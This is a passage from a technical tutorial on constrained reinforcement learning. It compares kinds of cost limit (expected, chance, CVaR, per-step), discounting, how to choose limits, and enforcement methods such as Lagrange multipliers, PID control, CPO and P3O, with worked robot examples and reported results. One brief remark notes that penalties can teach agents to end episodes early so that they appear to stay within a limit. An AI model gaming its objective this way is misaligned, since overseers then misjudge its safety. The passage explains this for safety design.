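$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right]=1.$$

Every episode now has to stay within the budget, and a good episode can't make up for a bad one. An undiscounted budget of 5 accepts P and rejects Q. (Some methods enforce such a budget by telling the agent how much of it remains, as a later section explains.)

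The limit on *almost-sure per-step cost* with a fixed threshold is

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)\le d]=1\quad\text{for every } t.$$

No single step may cost more than $d$. With an indicator cost, any threshold below 1 forbids all violations, so P and Q both fail. A threshold of 1 forbids nothing. The form is more useful with a graded cost. If the cost is the robot's speed and $d$ is 1 m/s, the robot may drive at 1 m/s indefinitely but may never reach 1.1 m/s. Wachi and colleagues give planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications and connect the form to control barrier functions.

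The last formulation replaces the fixed $d$ with a *changing threshold* $d_t$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)\le d_t]=1\quad\text{for every } t$$

This covers a car on a road where the speed limit changes. In the example, a threshold of 1 at step 100 and 0 at every other step accepts P and rejects Q.

Wachi and colleagues expect the almost-sure forms to give more safety and usually less reward, and they say the choice depends on the application. It also depends on whether the agent must be safe during training. Algorithms that aim to guarantee this typically use almost-sure per-step limits, while those that limit a total usually aim only for a safe final policy. Widely used software libraries mostly implement expected cumulative cost and almost-sure cumulative cost, so a designer who wants another form may also have to write the algorithm.

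### Conditional value at risk

A designer who can't rule out bad episodes can still limit how bad they are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average total cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed learning algorithms for limits on it. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode, then

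$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\left(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\right).$$

The number $\eta$ is a trial cut-off between ordinary episodes and bad ones. The formula takes the cut-off and adds the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed it. For Q with $\alpha = 0.05$, a cut-off of 0 gives the minimum, which is $0 + (0.05 \times 20)/0.05 = 20$. P's CVaR at the same $\alpha$ is 1. The choice of $\alpha$ matters as much as the limit. Over the worst 10% of episodes, Q's CVaR is 10, because half of those episodes have zero cost.

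A related measure, *value at risk*, is the smallest amount that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. For Q at 5% it is 0, even though the bad episodes cost 20. Keeping value at risk below $d$ is the same as requiring $\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\alpha$. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the fact that a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the same limit on value at risk. This holds because if more than 5% of episodes cost more than $d$, then all of the worst 5% do, so their average is also above $d$.

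Papers don't use these terms consistently. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), $\alpha$ is a confidence level, so the worst 5% of episodes corresponds to $\alpha = 0.95$. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses the name CVaR for a limit on $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C-d)]$, the excess over the budget averaged across all episodes. With a budget of 5, this average is 0 for P and 0.75 for Q, whereas their CVaRs are 1 and 20.

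The table applies each kind of limit to the two policies, without discounting. The expected number of visits to unsafe states equals the expected total cost here, so they share a row.

| Requirement | P | Q | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost (or visits) at most 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Expected cost at each step at most 0.1 | 1 at step 100 | 0.05 at steps 100–119 | Q |
| Chance of any violation at most 10% | 100% | 5% | Q |
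| Total cost at most 5 in every episode | Always 1 | Sometimes 20 | P |
| No cost at any step in any episode | Violated | Violated | Neither |
| Cost at most 1 at step 100 and 0 at other steps, in every episode | Met | Violated | P |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 5 | 1 | 20 | P |

If a single step in the zone ruins the robot's cargo, Q is better because it delivers 95% of loads intact. If the robot can enter the zone briefly but overheats after ten steps there, P is better.

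Trained policies can also look safe on average and still have very bad episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. In the easier constrained Goal task with the Point robot, CPO had an average cost of 19, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. None of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task kept the worst-tenth average within 25. However, only this CPO result met the limit on overall average cost, and the other eight exceeded it. Each result comes from only one to four training runs.

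Stricter constraints didn't always make the worst episodes safer. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on the Goal task, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two locomotion tasks with speed limits, several methods brought the cost of the worst episodes within the limit and kept the return. They suggest that this works only where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward, which seems plausible, though they didn't isolate the cause.

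Tail limits are also hard to estimate. In 100 test episodes, the worst tenth is ten episodes and the worst hundredth is one. According to *BCPPO* (2026), training signals from sampled tails can become noisier in proportion to $1/\alpha$, with $\alpha$ as the worst share. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost and so uses every episode:

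$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge\mu+\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}\qquad(\lambda>0)$$

Q has a mean of 1 and a variance of 19. The inequality therefore gives an upper bound of 54% on the chance of a total of 5 or more, when the true chance is 5%. A designer who enforced a 10% cap this way would reject Q even though it meets the cap. For a total of 20 or more, the inequality gives exactly 5%, which is correct. Tangri and Calliess report that their method was the only one to meet its probability limit reliably in all three of their test environments. However, it also rules out some policies that are safe enough.

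### Bounding the chance of any violation

Joint chance constraints are hard to train with. The basic method of Chen and colleagues gets a safety signal only from episodes with no violations, so an agent that violates the constraints in nearly every episode learns very little about safety. Some researchers therefore limit the expected number of violations instead.

This works because the number is never smaller than the probability. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If $N$ is 0, then $\mathbf{1}(N\ge1)$ is also 0. If $N$ is 1 or more, then $\mathbf{1}(N\ge1)$ is 1, which is no larger than $N$. So $\mathbf{1}(N\ge1)\le N$ in every episode, and averaging both sides over episodes gives

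$$\mathbb{P}(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[N]\;=\;\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

An undiscounted limit of 0.1 on the expected number of unsafe steps therefore guarantees at most a 10% chance of any violation.

The bound is exact only if no episode has more than one unsafe step. For P, the true probability and the bound are both 1. For Q, the true probability is 0.05 and the bound is 1, which is 20 times too high. Such loose bounds are normal in robotics, because a robot that is in a hazard zone at one step is usually still there at the next. With the customary limit of 25, the bound is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1.

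Relying on this bound becomes more restrictive as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues show that to guarantee a risk of at most $\delta$ in an episode of $T+1$ steps, the average share of unsafe steps has to be at most $\delta/(T+1)$. For a 5% risk over 1,000 steps, that limit is 0.005%, or one unsafe step in 20 episodes. Q would fail this test because its share of unsafe steps is 0.1%, even though its risk is exactly 5%.

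A limit on the probability of any unsafe step also gives only a loose bound on the expected number of unsafe steps, $\mathbb{E}[N]$. An episode can't have more than $T+1$ unsafe steps, so $\mathbb{E}[N]\le(T+1)\,\mathbb{P}(N\ge1)$. If a policy has a 5% chance of at least one unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode, the expected number can be anywhere from 0.05 to 50.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of limit on a simulated moon landing, where the target was for 95% of landings to stay below a set speed throughout. Without any constraint, 84.3% did. A cumulative limit raised this to 89.0%, and two versions of their probabilistic method reached 93.3% and 95.3%. On Safety Gym's Goal task with the Car robot, the probabilistic method had nearly twice the return of a cumulative one (14.6 against 7.9) and a safety score of 99% against 89%. But the two methods in the Safety Gym comparison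 also used different learning algorithms, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

The training signal for a joint chance constraint becomes very noisy in long episodes, so Chen and Paternain later proposed a compromise that constrains the expected number of fully safe *windows*, meaning runs of consecutive steps. With one-step windows, this becomes a limit on the expected number of violations, and with a window as long as the episode, it becomes the joint chance constraint.

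### Discounting and episode length

Discounting can hide late harm. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a violation at step 0 counts for 1 and one at step 500 counts for less than 0.007. Suppose the robot avoids hazards for its first 138 steps and then sits in one for the remaining 862. Its discounted total is about 24.98, so it meets a discounted limit of 25. If it sat in the hazard from the start, it would exceed the limit after 29 steps.

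Discounting costs can make sense if each step carries a 1% chance that the run ends, because later harm is then less likely to happen. But designers often discount for other reasons, as Roy and colleagues do when they discount their cost predictions for numerical stability.

The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested are trained on discounted costs but evaluated on undiscounted totals. An agent can therefore fail the evaluation because of late violations that had little weight in training. A limit on the tail of the cost distribution can have the same problem. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to discounted totals, so an episode with hundreds of late violations may not rank among the worst. The joint chance constraint and the per-step limits, as Wachi and colleagues define them, avoid this problem because they have no discount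 factor.

The meaning of a limit also depends on episode length. An undiscounted limit of 25 allows violations in 25% of steps in a 100-step episode, 2.5% in a 1,000-step episode and 0.25% in a 10,000-step episode. A designer who changes the episode length can rescale a limit on expected total cost in proportion.

A joint chance constraint has no such simple rule. If each step carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000. Under a 10% cap, this robot passes in the short episode and fails in the long one, although it drives the same way in both.

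An agent can also stay within the limit because its episode ends early. A robot that spends 20 steps in a hazard zone and then tips over at step 100 is within a limit of 25, even though it was in the zone for 20% of the episode. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can teach an agent to end its episodes as soon as possible.

### Choosing the limit

A limit of 25 means little to someone who doesn't know the cost function and the length of the episode. Roy and colleagues, who worked on characters for video games, wanted limits that a designer could write down directly. They use only indicator costs and divide both sides of the constraint by the total weight of the time steps:

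$$\frac{J_c(\pi)}{Z}\le\frac{d}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^t$$

The left side is now the share of time that the agent spends in violation, with earlier steps weighted more heavily if there is a discount. The right side is a number between 0 and 1. Without discounting, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.025. In practice, the cost is averaged over a batch of steps with equal weight, so late harm counts as much toward the limit as early harm.

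In one task, an agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. The designer can turn the marker requirement into a cost by swapping the 1s and 0s, so that a step counts as 1 when the agent looks away and 0 when it looks at the marker. The agent may then look away at most 10% of the time.

The researchers also tried to get this behaviour with fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each requirement. With two requirements, only two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and did the task well. With three, none of the 343 did, whereas the percentage limits required no search over weights.

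But a limit that is easy to state may still be hard to satisfy. Their multiplier method handled each of five requirements when it was imposed alone. When they imposed all five at once, the agent obeyed the limits but failed at the task. After they added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, it obeyed the limits and completed the task. Letting that requirement's multiplier also raise the weight of the main reward gave the best results and much faster progress on the task.

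A percentage is also an average, so no percentage limit can distinguish P from Q, which both spend 0.1% of their time in the hazard zone. Choosing 99% is still a judgement. It allows ten steps in lava per 1,000, which is probably fine for a game character.

Some researchers instead choose a limit by observing how an agent behaves without one. Roy and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and others, who first trained PPO without constraints to find the usual range of costs. This gives a limit that changes the agent's behaviour, but, like the speed limits in CRAX, it isn't based on the harm it is meant to prevent.

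Benchmarks often just use the customary limit of 25, which makes papers easier to compare. Tetteh and Fleming apply it both to the average episode and to the worst tenth of episodes. But a limit of 25 is much stricter for the worst tenth than for the average, and stricter still if every episode must meet it, so a designer who changes the formulation should also reconsider the number.

For a real machine, the designer can set the limit according to how much harm is acceptable. Suppose a warehouse runs a robot for 10,000 episodes a year and can accept ten in which it touches a person. That is a joint chance constraint with $\delta = 0.1\%$. To express the same requirement as an expected number of unsafe steps, the designer also needs to know how long contact lasts in a bad episode. If it averages 20 steps, the limit is 0.02 unsafe steps per episode. If the robot then learns to pull away after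 two steps, the same limit would allow 100 such episodes a year.

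## Enforcing the limit through penalties and multipliers

Once a designer has chosen a cost and a limit on it, training has to produce an agent that stays within the limit. One family of methods lets the agent take any action but changes the objective that training maximises. Most of these methods add a weighted penalty for cost, and they differ in how the weight is set and when the penalty applies.

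### Fixed penalties

The simplest method is the fixed penalty from earlier, which trains the agent on $r - wc$. It works with any learning algorithm and needs only the value of the cost at each step, but it doesn't use the limit $d$.

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard zone gains 3 reward and has a safety cost of 2. With a penalty weight of $w$, the shortcut's net reward is $3 - 2w$, so any weight above 1.5 deters the agent. If a shortcut in another task has the same safety cost but gains 10 reward, the weight must exceed 5 to deter the agent. An agent trained with $w = 2$ would avoid the first shortcut and take the second every time. A weight of 6 deters both, but it also deters any other crossing that has a safety cost of 2 and gains less than 12, including crossings that the limit would have allowed.

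*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) showed the problem on six simulated robots. Each robot had to move while keeping its average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. The table gives the torque and then the reward for an agent with no penalty, one with a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, and one with the paper's adjustable multiplier.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Adjustable multiplier |
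|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
| Half-Cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

The penalty weight of 0.1 worked for the Ant, which met the limit and kept 77% of its reward. With the same weight, the Half-Cheetah earned nothing, and the Swimmer lost most of its reward and still exceeded the limit. The Humanoid earned more with the penalty than without it, so chance probably explains some of the differences, but the failures are too large to dismiss as chance.

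Tessler and colleagues observe that robots with higher rewards tend to need larger penalty weights. Rewards also grow during training, so a weight that suits a skilled agent can make the penalty outweigh the reward early in training, and the agent then learns only to avoid cost.

A very large weight causes a different problem in the many algorithms that train a neural network to predict the total future reward from each state. A large penalty makes that total drop sharply at the edge of the unsafe region. Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020), in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a network fitted to such a drop also made errors on the safe side of the edge. They then trained 100 agents with each of three penalties to steer a simple vehicle within bounds on position and speed. With a constant penalty of 20 for any violation, 42 agents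 learned to stay within the bounds and drive well. That number rose to 48 with a penalty of 20 times the size of the violation, and to 83 when that multiplier started at 0.05 and doubled in stages to 20. The schedule makes a large weight easier to learn from, but researchers still have to choose the starting weight, the final weight and a rule for when to double.

Even a well-chosen fixed weight can't target a specific limit. In the earlier example of a fork in the road, the direct route gains two goals and adds 50 unsafe steps, and the best policy under a limit of 25 takes it half the time. The agent always prefers the direct route when the weight is below $2/50 = 0.04$ and the careful route when it is above. At exactly 0.04 it is indifferent, so the penalty doesn't push it towards an even split.

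### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that training adjusts. The method starts from the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and looks for the policy that makes $L$ as large as possible and the multiplier $\lambda$ that makes it as small as possible. When cost is above the limit, a larger $\lambda$ makes $L$ smaller, and when cost is below the limit, a smaller $\lambda$ does. Training repeats three steps:

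1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs to estimate $J_c$.
2. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Update the policy to increase $J_r - \lambda J_c$.

With $d = 25$ and $\eta = 0.001$, a policy that averages 45 unsafe steps raises $\lambda$ by 0.02, and one that averages 15 lowers it by 0.01. The update takes the maximum with 0 because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for driving through hazards.

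In the shortcut example, with any positive limit below 2, the multiplier climbs to about 1.5 in the first task and about 5 in the second. The designer doesn't have to know either number, which helps explain why the method is a standard baseline.

The method needs an estimate of the average total cost, a cost signal that the policy can learn from, and a limit that some policy can meet. If no policy can meet the limit, $J_c - d$ stays positive, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and the reward eventually stops affecting what the policy learns.

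Tessler and colleagues built their algorithm, RCPO, on this update. Its three parts learn at different speeds. The fastest is a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward minus $\lambda$ times future cost. The policy learns more slowly from the critic's predictions, and the multiplier changes slowest. The multiplier responds to the quantity being limited, such as average torque or the probability of a crash, while the critic uses a discounted sum of costs as a stand-in. RCPO can therefore limit quantities that aren't discounted sums.

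The proof that RCPO ends at a policy within the limit assumes that a policy meets the actual requirement whenever small changes to it can't lower the discounted cost any further. This is plausible for torque, since a robot can always apply less. It is harder to be sure of in a room full of hazards, where a robot may have to cross one hazard zone to get away from another.

The first test of RCPO used a grid where a rover has to reach a goal and shorter paths pass more rocks. The rover moves at random 5% of the time, so any path near rocks carries some risk. With crash limits of 1% and 50%, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a multiplier method without the critic. It ended below the torque limit on three of the six robots and slightly above it on the other three. Oddly, on Walker, the agent with no penalty already met the limit and earned a reward of 3,364, while RCPO earned 592 and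 slightly exceeded the limit.

With RCPO, the designer still has to choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. In the grid world, the multiplier started at 0.6 with a step size of 0.000025. On the robots, it started at 0 with a step size 50 times smaller, which also shrank over time to prevent oscillation. The same pair of values worked for all six robots, which was not true of any fixed weight.

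### Why the cost swings around the limit

Suppose the limit is 25, $\eta$ is 0.01, and a multiplier of 0.15 would hold the cost at the limit. The multiplier starts at 0, and the average costs of successive batches are 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5. The multiplier rises to 0.20 and then 0.30, and stays at 0.30 when the cost reaches 25. The agent is at the limit, but the multiplier is twice the 0.15 needed to hold it there, so the policy keeps getting more cautious. At costs of 15 and 5 the multiplier falls to 0.20 and then 0. With no penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid hazards, and the cycle starts again.

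*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. When the four-legged Doggo robot trained on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier both oscillated throughout training. The multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call *integral control*, and its peaks come a quarter of a cycle after the cost's.

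A simplified version of their analysis shows where the swings come from. Let the policy have a single adjustable number $x$, let $f(x)$ be the negative of the return, and let $g(x) = J_c - d$ be the excess cost. If training is smooth and the multiplier stays above zero, then

$$\dot x = -f'(x) - \lambda g'(x), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta\, g(x).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

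$$\ddot x + \big(f''(x) + \lambda g''(x)\big)\,\dot x + \eta\, g(x)\, g'(x) = 0.$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the middle term acts as friction. With little friction, the policy overshoots the limit and swings back.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, increasing the step size $\eta$ made the swings smaller and quicker until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. At a step size of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so in some updates the agent learned almost nothing about its task.

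Their solution is to borrow the *PID controller* from engineering. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative, and the multiplier becomes a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\, I + K_D\,\max(0,\ J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\big).$$

Here $I$ is the running sum of excess cost, kept at or above 0, and $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost at the previous update. The integral term alone gives the ordinary method. The proportional term responds to the current excess, so it starts to lower the penalty as soon as the cost drops below the limit. In the example above, with $K_P = K_I = 0.01$ and the same costs, the multiplier would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, rather than 0.20, when the cost reached 15. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $K_P\, g'(x)^2$, which is never negative, to the friction. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even before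 the cost reaches the limit.

On four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of values of $K_I$. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot on the Doggo task. However, the designer has to choose three settings instead of one. Noisy cost estimates also make the two new terms fluctuate unless the designer smooths them.

Other researchers have had less success with the PID method. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with an ordinary multiplier on its own set of tasks and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. The two results may not conflict, because Stooke and colleagues added up the excess over the limit across training, while *Saute RL* reported average and extreme costs. The PID method also did very badly in Ji and colleagues' Car robot comparison, described earlier. It seems to damp oscillation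 when tuned for the task, but the evidence doesn't show that it works everywhere.

No version of the multiplier handles a limit of zero well. Since cost is never negative, $J_c - 0$ is never negative, so the ordinary multiplier can never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. If it starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the agent stays overcautious permanently. With PID control, the proportional term can still shrink as the cost falls, but the integral term can't.

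### The scale of the cost

When a designer switches from measuring intrusion depth in centimetres to millimetres, every cost becomes 10 times larger, so the designer multiplies the limit by 10 to match. The safety requirement stays the same, because $J_c \le d$ and $10J_c \le 10d$ allow the same policies.

Changing the units of the cost changes training a great deal. Suppose the limit is 25 cm of total intrusion per episode, the current average is 35 cm, and the multiplier's step size $\eta$ is 0.001. In centimetres, the excess is 10 and the multiplier rises by 0.01, so the penalty for each centimetre of intrusion rises by 0.01. In millimetres, the excess is 100 and the multiplier rises by 0.1, but each centimetre now counts as 10 units, so the penalty for it rises by 1. The effective penalty rises 100 times as much in one update because the excess and the cost that the multiplier applies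 to are each 10 times larger.

If the right penalty is 0.15 per centimetre, the first version reaches it in 15 such updates, while the second overshoots it on the first update. The designer has to divide $\eta$ by 100 to restore the original behaviour. A step size copied from one paper to another can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude, even if both papers study the same hazard and requirement.

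The scale of the reward matters too. If every reward becomes 10 times larger, the right multiplier also becomes 10 times larger, and Stooke and colleagues note that all the controller settings must grow by the same factor to keep training the same. (Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO as unaffected by the scale of the reward. That may be true of where the multiplier can end up, but it isn't true of how long it takes to get there.)

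Stooke and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient at each update. On the Point robot's Goal task, the correction made training runs with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 nearly identical, although they had differed widely without it.

They didn't rescale the cost. The correction would remove one of the two factors of 10 in the millimetre example, because it cancels the size of the cost in the policy update. The excess $J_c - d$ would still be 10 times larger, so the penalty would still move 10 times as far. Dividing the excess by the limit $d$ would remove this second factor, but that isn't possible when $d$ is zero.

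### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the limit directly into each update instead of pricing the cost. Their method, CPO, asks which policy close to the current one has the highest predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

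The *advantage* $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more future reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy $\pi_k$ would get there on average, and $A_c$ is the same for cost. The averages use states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose. $D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\delta$ keeps this difference small because the predictions are reliable only when the new policy is similar to the current one.

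CPO has no penalty weight, so in this ideal form it avoids the problems in both worked examples. It forbids any shortcut that breaks the limit, whether the shortcut gains 3 or 10. Multiplying the costs and the limit by 10 multiplies both sides of the constraint by 10, so the update stays the same.

What it needs instead is a good estimate of how each action changes future cost, and the requirement has to be a limit on expected discounted cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

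$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. This is a real guarantee for each step of training, which multiplier methods lack. But it can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. The discounted total of an indicator cost can't exceed 100 in any case, so with a limit of 25 the guarantee is informative only if $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.054. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit, but they expect its steps to be too small to be practical.

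When CPO is over the cost limit and no nearby policy is within it, it takes the step that cuts cost the most, regardless of reward. Wagner and colleagues show with a small example how this can fail under a limit of zero. If the goal is behind a door and the robot sometimes hits things on the other side, CPO's updates never make it more likely to go through the door, because that would raise the chance of a collision. The robot stays safe but doesn't learn to reach the goal, even though it could learn to drive carefully past the door. On a circling task with the Car robot, Wagner and colleagues found that most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction that would improve reward or pointed partly away from it.

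Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available reduction in cost (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the ideal version reaches the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. The method is built for limits of zero and can't be set to an arbitrary positive limit.

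CPO is also slow, since each update involves calculations with a large matrix of second derivatives. FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross introduced in 2020, solves almost the same problem in two stages and needs only first derivatives. It first finds the ideal new policy without worrying about whether a neural network can represent it. For a problem of this kind, that policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

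Actions become more likely if they bring extra reward and less likely if they bring extra cost, and $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. The second stage trains the network to match the ideal policy as closely as possible.

FOCOPS needs the same cost predictions as CPO. The network trained in the second stage may not match the ideal policy from the first, so it can break the limit even when the ideal policy meets it. If training adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ with the update described above, the method again depends on the scale of the cost.

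### Penalties that begin near the limit

Another group of methods keeps a fixed weight but applies it only to the excess over the limit. P3O, from 2022, subtracts a hinge on the predicted total cost:

$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

This resembles a fixed penalty but behaves differently in the fork example. If the robot takes the direct route with probability $p$, it reaches an average of $2p$ more goals than it would on the careful route and takes an average of $50p$ unsafe steps. With any $\kappa$ above 0.04, the best choice is $p = 0.5$, which exactly reaches the limit. An ordinary penalty with the same weight would push $p$ to 0. The weight still has to exceed a threshold that depends on the task, but in theory a much larger weight does no harm, so a single large weight could serve several tasks.

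The sudden change at the limit can make training unstable. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, blame this change for the low returns of P3O and the older method IPO on tasks with speed limits. They describe both methods as applying a penalty only after a violation, which is true of P3O's hinge penalty but not of IPO's logarithmic barrier, which grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. The barrier's weakness is that it is undefined for a policy already over the limit, as an untrained one often is.

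Hazra and colleagues propose IP3O, which replaces the hinge with a smooth curve. If $x = J_c - d$ is the predicted excess, the penalty is $\kappa$ times

$$\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,\big(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\big) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

Above the limit, this is the same as P3O. Below it, the agent still gains a little by reducing cost further, but the gain fades as the cost falls, at a rate set by $\alpha$.

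In the fork example, $\alpha$ acts as a safety margin on the total cost. With $\kappa = 20$, the value Hazra and colleagues use, the best policy averages 21.9 unsafe steps instead of 25 when $\alpha = 0.5$, and 24.4 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Their paper includes a theorem that IP3O has the same solution as the original constrained problem whenever $\kappa$ is large enough. The fork is a counterexample, since the policy stops short of the limit and gives up some reward. A second theorem, which allows for such a loss, fits the example better.

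The margin is in units of cost, so multiplying the costs and limit by 10 without changing $\alpha$ would shrink the margin relative to the limit. Hazra and colleagues report fewer violations overall than the methods they compared theirs with on two of three test suites, but they had to choose $\alpha$ separately for each suite: 0.5 for speed limits, 0.1 for Safety-Gymnasium navigation and 1.0 for the third. When they varied $\alpha$ on two running robots, 0.1 gave more reward but frequent violations, and values above 0.5 added little safety.

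### Tasks made entirely of constraints

If training can set the weight on a cost, it might also set the relative weights of the parts of a reward. *Constraints as Rewards* does this for a six-legged robot with wheels that must stand up from an arbitrary pose. It sets the reward to zero and describes the whole task with constraints, each with its own multiplier. At the final step, every hip joint must be within 0.001 radians of its target, every knee within 0.001 metres, and the body almost parallel to the floor. The robot must also never fall over, touch the floor with its body, or swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second.

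The multipliers behaved much as the researchers hoped. The weight on falling over settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The weight on keeping the body level rose, then dropped once the robot had learned to do so, which gave the other requirements more influence. Policies trained with five hand-written rewards failed to reach the upright pose, but the policy trained on constraints reached it, and a real robot then stood up from all 19 starting poses tested.

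The claim to remove hand-tuned weights is therefore true in a narrow sense. Nobody chose how much a radian of hip error matters compared with a collision, but people did choose the thresholds of 0.001, 2 and the rest, the step size for the multipliers, how often to update them, and a training schedule that began with easy poses. Thresholds are easier to check than weights, but they can still be wrong, and one that is too tight can make training focus less on everything else. When the researchers added the requirements one group at a time, the score for the final pose fell from 0.925 to 0.896.

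The zero limits didn't hold exactly either. With all the constraints in place, the robot's body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time. The multiplier for contact kept growing during training, as one would expect when contact can't fall below its limit of zero.

The learning algorithm also mattered a lot. With the same constraints, PPO-Lagrangian never learned to stand up, while the paper's own multiplier method did. The researchers don't claim that every reward function would have failed, and five attempts are not many. They also note that constraints alone don't suit a task such as walking as fast as possible, which has no threshold at which the robot has done enough.

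## Enforcing the limit by changing actions, episodes or state

Penalties and multipliers make an unsafe action less rewarding, but the agent can still take it. A designer can impose the limit in three other ways. A program can alter an unsafe action before the robot carries it out, training can cut off the reward that follows a violation, and the state can include how much of the cost budget is left.

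### Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on methods that guarantee safety at every step, both during and after training. It sorts the methods into masking, replacement and projection.

All of these methods need a *safety check*, a function that approves an action in a given state only if it can prove the action safe. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one. It works out every state the action could lead to, allowing for disturbances, and confirms that each one is safe and leaves at least one safe action for the next step. A robot moving at full speed 10 cm from a pillar hasn't hit anything yet, but it may have no action left that avoids a crash.

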